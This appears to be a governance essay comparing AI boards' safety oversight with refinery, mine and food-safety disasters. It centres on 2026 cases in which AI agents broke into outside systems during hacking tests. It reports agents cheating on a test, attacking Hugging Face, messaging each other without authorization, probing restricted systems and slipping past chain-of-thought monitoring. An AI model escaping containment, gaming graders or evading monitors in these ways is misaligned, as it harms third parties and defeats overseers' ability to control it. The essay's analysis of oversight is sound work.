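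Staff can also make these figures look better than they should. At Texas City, they ticked off steps in the startup procedure that they had not carried out, and marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not review the computer records that showed it. These would be Tier 3 events today, and a count based on operators' reports would have missed them.

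### What could mislead an AI board

Refusal rates may be the closest equivalent to an injury rate. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests, such as for help making a weapon, that a model turns down. Developers can measure it on thousands of requests, and it tends to improve when they work on it. It also helps them judge how easily people can misuse a model. But nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no harmful request to refuse.

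A benchmark score, the share of a standard set of tasks that a model completes, may not reveal a danger that arises during the benchmark itself. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face. Most already had the answers through cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the grader made no such check and that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. A director who saw only the scores would not have learned of the break-in.

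Pre-release tests cover only models that a company is about to sell, but the model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. A board could have received a perfect record on these tests without learning that this model existed. Experts also disagree about what the tests show, even for the models they cover.

Directors would learn more from the number of overdue fixes and the number of containment failures, in which an AI system gets outside the limits its developer set. They also need to know how much of the company's internal work is monitored. Many current models reason in text, called the chain of thought, before they act, and developers can run automated monitors that check this text for signs of trouble.

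The chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI now uses were not running on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. Even so, a report giving the share of internal work under monitoring would have shown the gap in monitoring beforehand.

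OpenAI said it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have to find out what the models could do. That is a good reason to turn off refusals, since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks, but a weaker reason to go without monitors, which can read a model's reasoning without stopping it from finishing the task.

When OpenAI searched its old records after the attack, it found that unauthorized messages between agents had become more common over one training run, as had attempts to probe parts of the system the agents had no legitimate reason to access. These trends resemble the rise in leaks at Texas City. BP's executives had the leak count before the explosion and needed to take it seriously, but OpenAI had no such count until after the attack, so it first needed to collect the figures.

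Monitoring more of the work helps only if someone responds to what it finds. Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting trouble in one agent's record is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions of them, and concluded that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection. That seems too pessimistic if OpenAI's estimate is even roughly right, but his objection is a good reason to report response times as well. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs before the attack. The company is now building a system meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident.

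### Two specimen reports

The two reports below are illustrations, with invented figures for an invented company. Both describe the same quarter, and both could be accurate.

> *Illustration A, a reassuring report.* We released two models this quarter, and both passed every pre-release test. They refused 99.2% of harmful requests, up from 98.7% last quarter. Our safety benchmark scores rose again, and 97% of staff completed safety training. We rate our overall status green.

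> *Illustration B, an informative report.* Automated monitors covered 62% of our AI agents' internal work, down from 71% last quarter, because two new projects started without them. We do not know what happened in the other 38% of the work. The monitors found 14 containment failures, up from 9. In the slowest case, staff took 11 days to respond. Seven fixes from earlier incidents are overdue, the oldest by 94 days. The head of safety wants to stop the two new projects until they have monitors. The head of research disagrees, and the board needs to decide.

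A director can do little with the first report except approve it. The second describes a disagreement between two managers, which a chief executive would normally settle before the meeting, and identifies what the company doesn't know.

Directors would need to read the count of failures together with the share of work under monitoring. If failures are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, the true total rose from about 13 (9 ÷ 0.71) to about 23 (14 ÷ 0.62), a steeper rise than the raw count suggests. If instead the company had doubled its monitoring from 31% to 62% and the count had doubled from 7 to 14, the estimated total would be about 23 in both quarters. A board that looked only at the count would blame managers for finding existing problems, and the managers might then look less hard. The estimate is also too low if the unmonitored work is the riskiest, as it might well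 be when a company leaves monitors off its hacking tests.

### What AI boards are known to receive

The public knows more about when AI boards get safety information than about what the reports contain. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the SSC on major releases, and the SSC also oversaw the review of the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 required executives who decided to release a model under its procedures to share the report on the model's dangerous capabilities with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing it.

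Both companies tied these regular briefings to decisions about new models. Directors need such reports, but the reports would not necessarily cover an internal model during a test. It is not clear whether either board also gets regular figures on containment failures, monitoring or overdue fixes. The SSC may have requested these figures when it asked for more information, but Kolter did not disclose what those requests covered.

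### Whether publishing more test results helps

AI developers can reply that they are far more open than refiners were. They publish the results of tests on their new models in long documents, often called system cards. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, whereas BP took almost nine months to publish its own report on Texas City. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 records of what its agents did, including their reasoning, and the two groups published 91 pages of analysis.

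An outside expert who reads a system card may notice something that directors missed. This is an advantage, since nobody outside BP could have done the same with the refinery's internal audits. But BP's directors had plenty of reports and still lacked a few figures that somebody in the company already had. Hundreds of pages of good test results could even make an AI board less likely to ask what the tests leave out.

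Developers also choose most of what they publish. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's account. Küsters argued that the attack probably falls outside the incident-reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

In Contra Costa County, California, officials collected information on refineries' near misses and small incidents as well as disasters. George Miller, who chaired the House Committee on Education and Labor, told the 2007 hearing that anyone could learn from the county's website that one local refinery had had ten fires, explosions and chemical releases in three years. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a public count of containment failures, including harmless ones. If California's allegations about OpenAI's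 undisclosed incidents are right, a company can publish a great deal about its tests and still leave out most of its containment failures.

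## When the chief executive is the board's main source

Directors can ask for a count of containment failures only if they know that such failures happen. The chief executive is often the person best placed to tell them, and also attends board meetings, approves the papers and decides which other managers speak. If the board has no independent source of information, it cannot tell whether failures have happened when the chief executive doesn't mention any.

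If a chief executive does not tell the board about a danger, directors cannot easily find out whether the omission was deliberate or the chief executive had not heard of the danger either.

### What Pike River's directors did not read

On November 19, 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, killing 29 men. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy examined what the board had known. The chairman, John Dow, had spent his career in metal mining, and apparently none of the directors had experience of the local underground coal industry. They met every month and read a report from the mine. Its safety section, as at Texas City, consisted mainly of injury figures. The commission found no sign that directors had received evidence that the mine's ventilation or gas monitoring worked.

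Dow and one other director formed a health, safety and environment committee. Its charter required a meeting every six months, but by the time of the explosion it had not met separately for 13 months. Dow said this was because the whole board was taking more interest in safety. The committee got its information from the health and safety manager, and Dow saw no need to hear from others. He said they could raise any concerns with him, for example at company dinners or barbecues.

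The board could have learned much more from two outside reviews in 2010. In one, Hawcroft, which surveyed the mine for its insurers, rated a methane explosion as "possible" and repeated its 2009 advice that the company carry out a broad risk assessment. Dow knew about the survey but did not read it, and nobody briefed the board on it.

Dow had helped start the second review. In August 2009, a colleague told him of concerns about training and culture at the mine. Dow discussed them with David Stewart, a mining consultant, who suggested auditing the mine's compliance with the law. Dow referred him to Peter Whittall, one of the company's two most senior managers. Stewart visited the mine eight times between February and April 2010. He found that it had no remote gas monitoring connected to the control room and that its ventilation shaft was impractical as a second way out. He sent his reports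 to the managers. Dow asked him how the work had gone, but never asked to see the reports.

The chairman could have obtained this independent evidence by asking for it, but he thought that following up such findings was the managers' job. He told the commission that governance and management were as separate as church and state, and the commission rejected the comparison. Lawyers showed him records of six occasions within five days in October 2010 when methane had exceeded 5% of the air, roughly the level at which it can explode. He called these operational incidents and said he would have expected managers to tell the board at its next meeting.

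The directors eventually asked about safety on November 15, four days before the mine exploded. They questioned the general manager, Douglas White, who was attending his first board meeting. According to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*, the board heard that managing methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem. Directors who had read Stewart's findings could have challenged that answer.

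Other warnings seem to have stopped with senior managers. Harry Bell, a former mines inspector, said he had phoned Whittall with "extreme" concerns about gas. A lawyer for the dead men's families told the inquiry that Whittall never passed this on to Dow, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Chairman 'horrified' over list of incidents*. Dow also did not know that the safety manager had resigned twice, according to the same newspaper's *Pike River chairman criticises former chief executive*.

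Accounts differ on what Dow concluded from this. Barrett's *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures* reported that he acknowledged the system had failed. The commission recorded that he accepted that many serious incidents had not reached the board, but did not accept that the reporting systems did not work. It described his general attitude as being that things were under control unless someone told him otherwise. *Improving corporate governance*, a later chapter of the commission's report, advised directors to obtain independent evidence that their company's safety plan is effective.

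New Zealand law at the time gave directors little reason to do so. Prosecutors could charge a director over a company's safety offence only if the director had ordered it, agreed to it or taken part in it, so a director who knew nothing was fairly safe from prosecution. The commission recommended a review of directors' legal responsibilities.

### Blue Bell and the duty to try

Ignorance is a weaker defence in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated. Directors there must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's central risks. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. The best-known recent example concerns Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream manufacturer whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people.

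A shareholder sued Blue Bell's directors on the company's behalf, and Strine (2019) set out the complaint in the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Inspectors had reported problems at the company's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Paul Kruse, the chief executive, ran the plants with his cousin and also became chairman in 2014. The minutes of that year's board meetings do not mention listeria, but they do record good news. In April, directors heard about "a good report" from the state's environmental agency, and in September they heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

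On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later but did not discuss the finding. Directors first discussed it on February 25, two days after the company began a limited recall, and left the response to managers. A month later, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff. Blue Bell recalled all its products on April 20.

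A lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell did have safety controls, and the shareholder's complaint was that they had worked badly, which is not enough under Caremark. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because it was looking for the board's own controls over food safety, a central risk for a company that made only ice cream. According to the complaint, Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time for the subject at board meetings, and no rule requiring managers to send directors the important safety reports.

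An "utter failure" even to attempt a reasonable reporting system is bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. Directors may then have to pay damages themselves, because Delaware lets a company shield them from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it had to assume the complaint was accurate. Its opinion is good evidence of what the law requires but weaker evidence of what happened at Blue Bell. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed a similar claim to proceed against Boeing's directors over two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX.

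Blue Bell's directors also argued that the company had complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explained that, according to the court, this did not show that the board was monitoring food safety. The directors of an AI developer would probably get the same answer if they pointed to their staff's tests and procedures. But the law firm did not consider the decision a dramatic change, since a board still only has to try to monitor such risks.

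Caremark requires directors only to try, a low standard that Pike River's board might well have met. The board had a safety committee with a written charter and received a safety report every month. A court would have found it harder to fault those arrangements than Blue Bell's, although directors learned almost nothing about the danger from them. The SSC's existence would similarly help OpenAI's directors show that they had tried, but it would not show that the committee receives the warnings it needs.

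### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) uses a mathematical model to show how appointing tougher, more independent directors in response to these failures can backfire. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, so anything he tells directors to get better advice also helps them overrule him.

In the model, a company must choose one project from a very large number. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth examining. The directors have the expertise to find the best project in that group, but they have time to study only one group and may not know which it is unless he tells them. After studying it, they try to take over the decision. If they succeed, they choose the best project for shareholders. Otherwise, the chief executive decides, with their advice. He prefers a somewhat different project and values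 being in control for its own sake.

Independent directors try harder to take over, because opposing the chief executive costs them less than it costs directors whose careers depend on him. Directors of either kind try harder when they are well informed, since they then have a better project to put in place of his. The chief executive shares what he knows if

*A* ≥ *p* × (*b* − *v*)

where *A* is the value to him of better advice and *p* is how much sharing raises the chance that the board takes over. Control is worth *b* to him, and *v* is a partial consolation: if the board is going to take over anyway, he would rather it chose well.

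Suppose that he gains 10 from better advice and loses 100 if he loses control, after allowing for the consolation. With a friendly board, sharing raises the chance of a takeover by 5 percentage points, an average loss of 5, so he shares. With a stricter board, it raises the chance by 20 points, an average loss of 20, so he says nothing. These numbers are invented, but the model has the same kind of turning point. *p* rises in proportion to the board's independence, and beyond a certain level of independence the chief executive never shares. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that hears more, though in some cases a strict board is still best for them even if he tells it nothing.

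Adams and Ferreira argue in a footnote that directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what information they need, which would make it hard for them to punish a chief executive for withholding it. Blue Bell's directors were in a similar position. They could not have complained about missing listeria results if they did not know that the tests had come back positive.

The model also suggests separating the two roles, as in countries where one board works with management and another supervises it. Independence then does no harm, because the chief executive can get advice without informing the people who might overrule him. Adams and Ferreira suggest that board committees can achieve some of this separation. But a committee that only monitors gives the chief executive no advice in return for information, so *A* in the formula falls to zero and a chief executive who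 values control highly has no reason to volunteer anything. If the SSC mainly decides whether to delay releases, as its public role suggests, it needs its own sources of information more than a board that also helps with strategy does.

Several of the model's assumptions fit safety warnings poorly. In the model, the chief executive always has the information, but in July 2026 even the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the agents' message board. The model's chief executive can also stay silent but cannot lie, and no other manager can tell the board what he leaves out. Finally, the model is about choosing investments. A chief executive who hides a methane leak takes a bigger risk than one who hides a bad investment idea, because he would also lose his job if there were an explosion. That gives him a reason to speak up that the model leaves out, at least if he believes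 the danger is real.

The result is theoretical, and Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be hard to test directly how much managers tell their boards. Later models have complicated it. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016), in *Biased Boards*, found that a slightly friendly board is best when the chief executive knows much more than the directors and the directors cannot commit in advance to how they will treat him. If they can, a slightly hostile board may be better. This lends some support to agreeing beforehand what managers must report and how the board will respond, which may make a strict board less likely to frighten the chief executive into withholding information.

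### What OpenAI's earlier board was told

The best evidence about how an AI developer's chief executive informed his board comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed that Altman had betrayed its charitable mission. Much of the testimony concerned the board that briefly removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

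Tasha McCauley had been an OpenAI director since 2018 when she voted to dismiss Altman. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a California news site that reported from the courtroom, she said in a video deposition that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. The concerns she listed about Altman included lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

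Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that three other people had also accused Altman of dishonesty: Helen Toner, who served on the board with McCauley; Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, Molo told Altman that the accusations included lying about OpenAI's safety processes. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* also reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from all three to attack Altman's credibility. A lawyer's summary is less reliable than a witness's own words, and the judge reminded jurors that what lawyers say is not evidence. In a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, Toner had said, though not under oath, that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

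In the most specific allegation, Molo contended that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofit organizations. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on the facts Molo described and, as the Piedmont Exedra noted, was not deciding whether they were true.

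Altman denied deceiving anyone, testifying that he had not been trying to mislead the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. Under cross-examination, he agreed that trust between him and the board had broken down but disputed Molo's account of what others had said about him. Zico Kolter, who now chairs the SSC, told the court that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he could not say from experience what the 2023 directors had heard.

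The court did not decide whether Altman had misled the board. On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU reported.

McCauley's testimony deserves the most weight among the accusations because she was describing under oath what she and her fellow directors had believed. She did have a reason to defend her vote to dismiss Altman, just as he had a reason to defend himself. But their disagreement matters less for a comparison with Pike River than it did at trial. Even if there were only misunderstandings, OpenAI's directors relied on Altman for information in 2023 and stopped trusting what he gave them. The same dependence was the main condition behind the failures at the two older companies.

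Unlike the boards of Pike River and Blue Bell, McCauley's board received some information that bypassed the chief executive. Her concerns included complaints from OpenAI's own senior leaders. But this route was improvised and depended on executives who were willing to criticize their boss to the people who could dismiss him. The directors learned that they might be missing information, but this was less useful than receiving the information itself.

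### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Directors who doubt their chief executive need another source of information. At OpenAI, one possible source was the Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety across several teams, including Preparedness.

According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The *OpenAI Report Card* gives an earlier date for the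 team's dissolution, before the attack.

Both sides do agree that OpenAI now makes different senior staff responsible for different dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI said that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW argued that no single team now sees all the dangers. But it also said the change might help, because people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, whereas specialists who work beside the engineers may act on them. This is a fair point, given that OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May without understanding what it meant.

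The change could leave the board better informed if the SSC speaks to each specialist separately, but worse informed if its only source is Jain, who depends on people working inside the teams whose models they assess. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the SSC speaks to the specialists separately.

### What the companies promise in writing

Beyond OpenAI, the broadest evidence on independent channels comes from the companies' safety frameworks. These are published policies on how a developer will identify and control catastrophic risks. Most name the levels of dangerous capability at which the developer will add safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk, rated the frameworks of 12 companies.

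They drew up 65 criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave some more weight than others. They gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and recorded the supporting passages and their reasoning. They then combined the scores in four areas, including risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the board oversees.

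The median score for risk governance was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who can report to people above a manager. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Total scores across all four areas ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

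Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in a young field. That is a better excuse for low scores in measuring AI risks, where the methods are still new, than in governance, where companies can copy older industries or each other. A company that matched the best existing promise on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between this best-available score and the median was wider for governance than for any other area.

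The raters acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal that some of them wrote, so a company that manages risk well in a different way could lose marks. They scored what each framework promises, which may differ from what the company does. For example, a developer might have excellent internal auditors but not mention them in its framework.

A rating based on a company's disclosures can also be too high. In September 2010, two months before its mine exploded, Pike River Coal told the New Zealand stock exchange that it had a board committee for health and safety, monthly reports to directors on its main risks and "a strong safety culture". Anyone rating the company on that document would have given it good marks.

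## What boards lose when there are no physical accidents

The explosion at Pike River discredited what the company had told the stock exchange about its safety culture. High-hazard companies have often learned from such accidents how dangerous an operation had become. AI developers have had no explosions, so their boards may lack a source of information that the boards of refiners and mine owners got only after people had died.

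### What an accident gives a board

BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other injury, but no manager could have described the 15 deaths at Texas City to the directors as routine maintenance. Directors hear about an accident from reporters, the police and bereaved families, so they do not depend on a junior employee to recognize a warning or on several managers to pass it on. At OpenAI in May 2026, a junior employee did not recognize the warning.

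An accident also brings investigators who do not need the company's permission. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board can enter a site, demand documents and compel testimony, though it cannot fine anyone. Much of what the public knows about rising leaks and neglected tasks at the Texas City refinery comes from the agency's two-year investigation. At Pike River, the chairman had to answer a royal commission's questions about reports he had never asked to see.

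After an accident, directors also know how much one can cost. The Deepwater Horizon blowout cost BP more than $60 billion. Before an accident, a head of safety has to ask for money to prevent something that has never happened. Afterwards, directors can compare the amount requested with the cost of the accident.

### The weak evidence of a clean record

Directors of a company that has never had a disaster may take this as a sign of safety. It is a weak sign when disasters are rare. If they happen at random, at a steady rate of *r* per site per year, the chance of having none in *n* site-years (one site-year is one site operating for one year) is

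P(none) = e^(−*r* × *n*)

A company with five refineries accumulates 25 site-years in five years. If the true rate of disasters is 1 in 50 per site per year, the chance of having none in that time is e^(−0.5), or 61%. At a rate of 1 in 500, it is 95%. The first rate is ten times the second, but the company would probably have a clean record at either one.

The disaster-free record is some evidence of safety, since it is about 1.6 times as likely at the safer company as at the more dangerous one. A director who began by thinking the two disaster rates equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at about three in five. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower rate, she would need about 166 site-years without a disaster, or 33 years at all five refineries.

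Near misses separate the two companies much faster. The table assumes that each has ten near misses for every disaster.

| Over 25 site-years | Disaster rate of 1 in 50 | Disaster rate of 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no disaster | 61% | 95% |
| Average number of near misses | 5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least three near misses | 88% | 1% |

A board that counted near misses would usually find out whether it was running the safer or the more dangerous company. The ratio of ten is invented, and the method works only for near misses that could have become the disaster in question. Counting injuries such as broken wrists would repeat BP's mistake of judging process safety by personal injury rates.

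An AI developer's clean record is even weaker evidence, because the formula assumes that the site stays the same. A refinery changes slowly, but an AI developer's models can change quickly. Anthropic first ran cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, using 40 challenges, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the spring of 2026, it was testing models that could break into real organizations, so the absence of accidents in 2025 was poor evidence about those models.

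The record may also be wrong. Everyone at a refinery notices an explosion, but when a Claude model got into an outside organization's systems in April 2026, Anthropic did not find out until July. In the meantime, anyone at the company who asked would have heard that nothing like this had ever happened.

### How long the lesson lasts

Accidents are useful to a board only if companies learn from them. Some scholars doubt that they do, because managers can dismiss a disaster as a fluke and investigators can focus on finding someone to blame. Madsen (2009) tested this in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* by examining how a past accident at American coal mines changed the chance of another. He used federal records for 1983 to 2006, which covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents.

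A fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster* (2009), published by Madsen's university. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years. A fatal accident at one mine also reduced the chance of one at any other American mine, but only by 2.5% to 3%. Minor accidents cut the chance of a fatal accident at the same mine by 7% for one year.

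The 85% figure is probably less precise than it looks. Madsen put the average at one fatal accident per mine every 250 years. At that rate, 938 accidents should lead to seven or eight repeats at the same mines within two years (938 × 2 ÷ 250), and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Both numbers were probably higher, since mines that have one accident are likely to be larger or more dangerous than most, but the estimate may still rest on a difference of only a few accidents. Some mines may also have dug less coal after an accident, which would make them safer even if nobody had learned from it.

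Madsen could not tell from his data why the effect faded. He guessed that people forget or leave, since 37% of the industry's workers changed jobs each year. If they left at random, about 40% of those who were there for the accident would remain after two years and 10% after five. These figures fit the pattern well but don't prove the explanation. Directors often stay longer than that, so a board could help the company remember by asking each year what had happened to the changes made after the last accident.

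The gap between 85% and 3% is bad news for AI developers, which have had no disaster of their own and must learn from minor events and from each other. We have no reason to expect the coal-mining percentages to hold for software companies, but if the order of the three effects does, a developer's own small incidents will change its behavior only slightly and briefly.

### When a near miss looks like a success

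People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers often judge near misses as successes because nothing bad happened, and so feel safer afterwards. The paper distinguishes statistical risk, which a person can calculate, from the risk the person feels.

In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data about past failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. This let them test whether near misses change people's choices when the failure data are the same. They argue that near misses make people feel less at risk, which encourages them to take bigger chances the next time.

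It can be reasonable to feel safer after a storm that does no damage. Someone who does not know how dangerous storms are learns that storms happen and that this one was survivable. The second fact may deserve some weight, but it deserves very little if good data on damage are already available or if the person knows that the storm turned away at the last minute.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied when near misses lead people to take more risk and when they lead them to take less. Participants made decisions about a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise, and an oil rig threatened by a storm. The study counted an event as a near miss only if chance alone prevented the harm, which excluded last-minute rescues. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*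 (2015), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. Whoever writes the board paper can influence whether directors see a near miss this way. The writer could describe the same event as "the agent left the test environment, and no customer data was lost" or as "the agent left the test environment, and we did not notice for three months".

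These experiments used imagined situations in which participants had little to lose, so they are better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strongly it affects a board. Evidence from NASA suggests that leaders can also affect whether staff report near misses. Madsen studied two decades of faults on the agency's unmanned flights and found that staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). A board can therefore receive fewer near-miss reports when safety has become a lower priority, which is when it most needs them.

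### The intrusions of 2026

Four AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had got into outside systems without permission during tests. The table also includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models used outside services without permission but apparently did not break into them.

| Developer | What its models reached | Who discovered it | When the public learned |
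|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face, which stopped it; OpenAI's staff later traced it to their own agents | July 16, with OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Anthropic | Three organizations, from April | Anthropic, in a review of its own tests | July 30 |
| OpenAI | A real website, in a contractor's tests | The contractor, which told OpenAI on July 29 | August 4 |
| OpenAI and another developer | Outside accounts and services, in the UK institute's tests | The institute, on July 28 | August 4 |
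| Meta | An outside company's service | Meta's announcement did not make this clear | August 5 |
| Google | Three companies' systems, in May | The contractor, which told developers in late July | September 18 |

These events did real damage, though nobody was hurt, and all of them were near misses compared with the catastrophes that people fear from AI. In the worst of Anthropic's three cases, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organization's data. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also compromised a customer of a second technology company, Modal Labs.

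Accounts of the Hugging Face attack differ on who noticed it. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, while Reuters wrote that the company did not detect it until after others had contained it. Both can be true, since OpenAI's staff traced the activity to their own agents several days after Hugging Face had stopped it. The order of events matters more to a director than the wording, because the victim's security team caught an attack that OpenAI's own monitoring had not.

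Neither of the two victim organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic found the intrusions only because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement of July 21. It began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and identified all three cases by July 24. On July 27, it told the contractor that had run the tests. Two days later, the contractor told OpenAI about the break-in at the real website.

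So each discovery led to the next, starting with a victim that happened to have good security. OpenAI's alert of July 19 might have started the same sequence a few days later. But nobody at Anthropic had found the company's own cases in the roughly three months before that, and Google's went unreported from May to late July.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. An employee who read 1,000 random runs would have had a 96% chance of finding none of the six. The company still spotted the first suspicious runs on the first day of its review, because it knew what to look for. Deciding to search seems to have been harder than the search itself, and a director could have prompted that decision by asking whether any model had ever reached the internet during a test.

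The UK institute did better. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). They found 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, which may have made its staff more alert to how the models used it. The institute told OpenAI on August 3, six days after finding the problem.

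### One contractor and four developers

The contractor was Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability for several developers. In the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI, the models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, reported that Meta also blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, named Google as the fourth company involved and argued that the episode was less about what the models could do than about how the companies managed a supplier.

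Anyone who counted four companies as losing control separately could reasonably revise that count, because all four cases resulted from one mistake. A board that treats them as independent evidence will overestimate how often such mistakes happen. It may also underestimate how far one mistake can spread, since several developers relied on the same contractor to test for the same danger.

But one mistake does not explain all the incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which the name invented for a fictional company turned out to belong to a real website. Anthropic wrote that its three cases involved three different scenarios, and the Hugging Face attack and the events at the UK institute had nothing to do with Irregular. Between April and July, developers and testers had at least three separate failures to keep models inside their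 limits.

Constantin wrote that Irregular told four developers in late July that their models had breached outside systems, but Anthropic says it told Irregular. Irregular's statement that it acted after working with one of its customers fits Anthropic's account better. If that account is right, the contractor hired to find dangerous behavior learned of it from a client.

Irregular explained that these cases were hard to detect. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious-looking behavior anyway. This is a fair point about automatic monitoring, but it is less convincing about the basic error, which someone could have found before the tests by checking whether the machines could reach the internet.

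The public learned of the shared cause slowly. On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later, although Irregular had told the affected developers in late July. Irregular said it timed its own report so that its customers could announce first. A contractor has good reason to respect its clients' confidentiality, but this let each company decide when the others' boards could learn from its case.

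### What changed after the intrusions

The Hugging Face attack got the attention of OpenAI's board in a way that the warning in May apparently had not. The board's Safety and Security Committee did not need to be persuaded that the attack had happened. By July 21, managers were regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions and their effects, and OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions were slowing its research.

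Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused, for two weeks, a form of training that prepares its models for release. In September, the Associated Press reported that the company had again paused training, this time of its latest models, after agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

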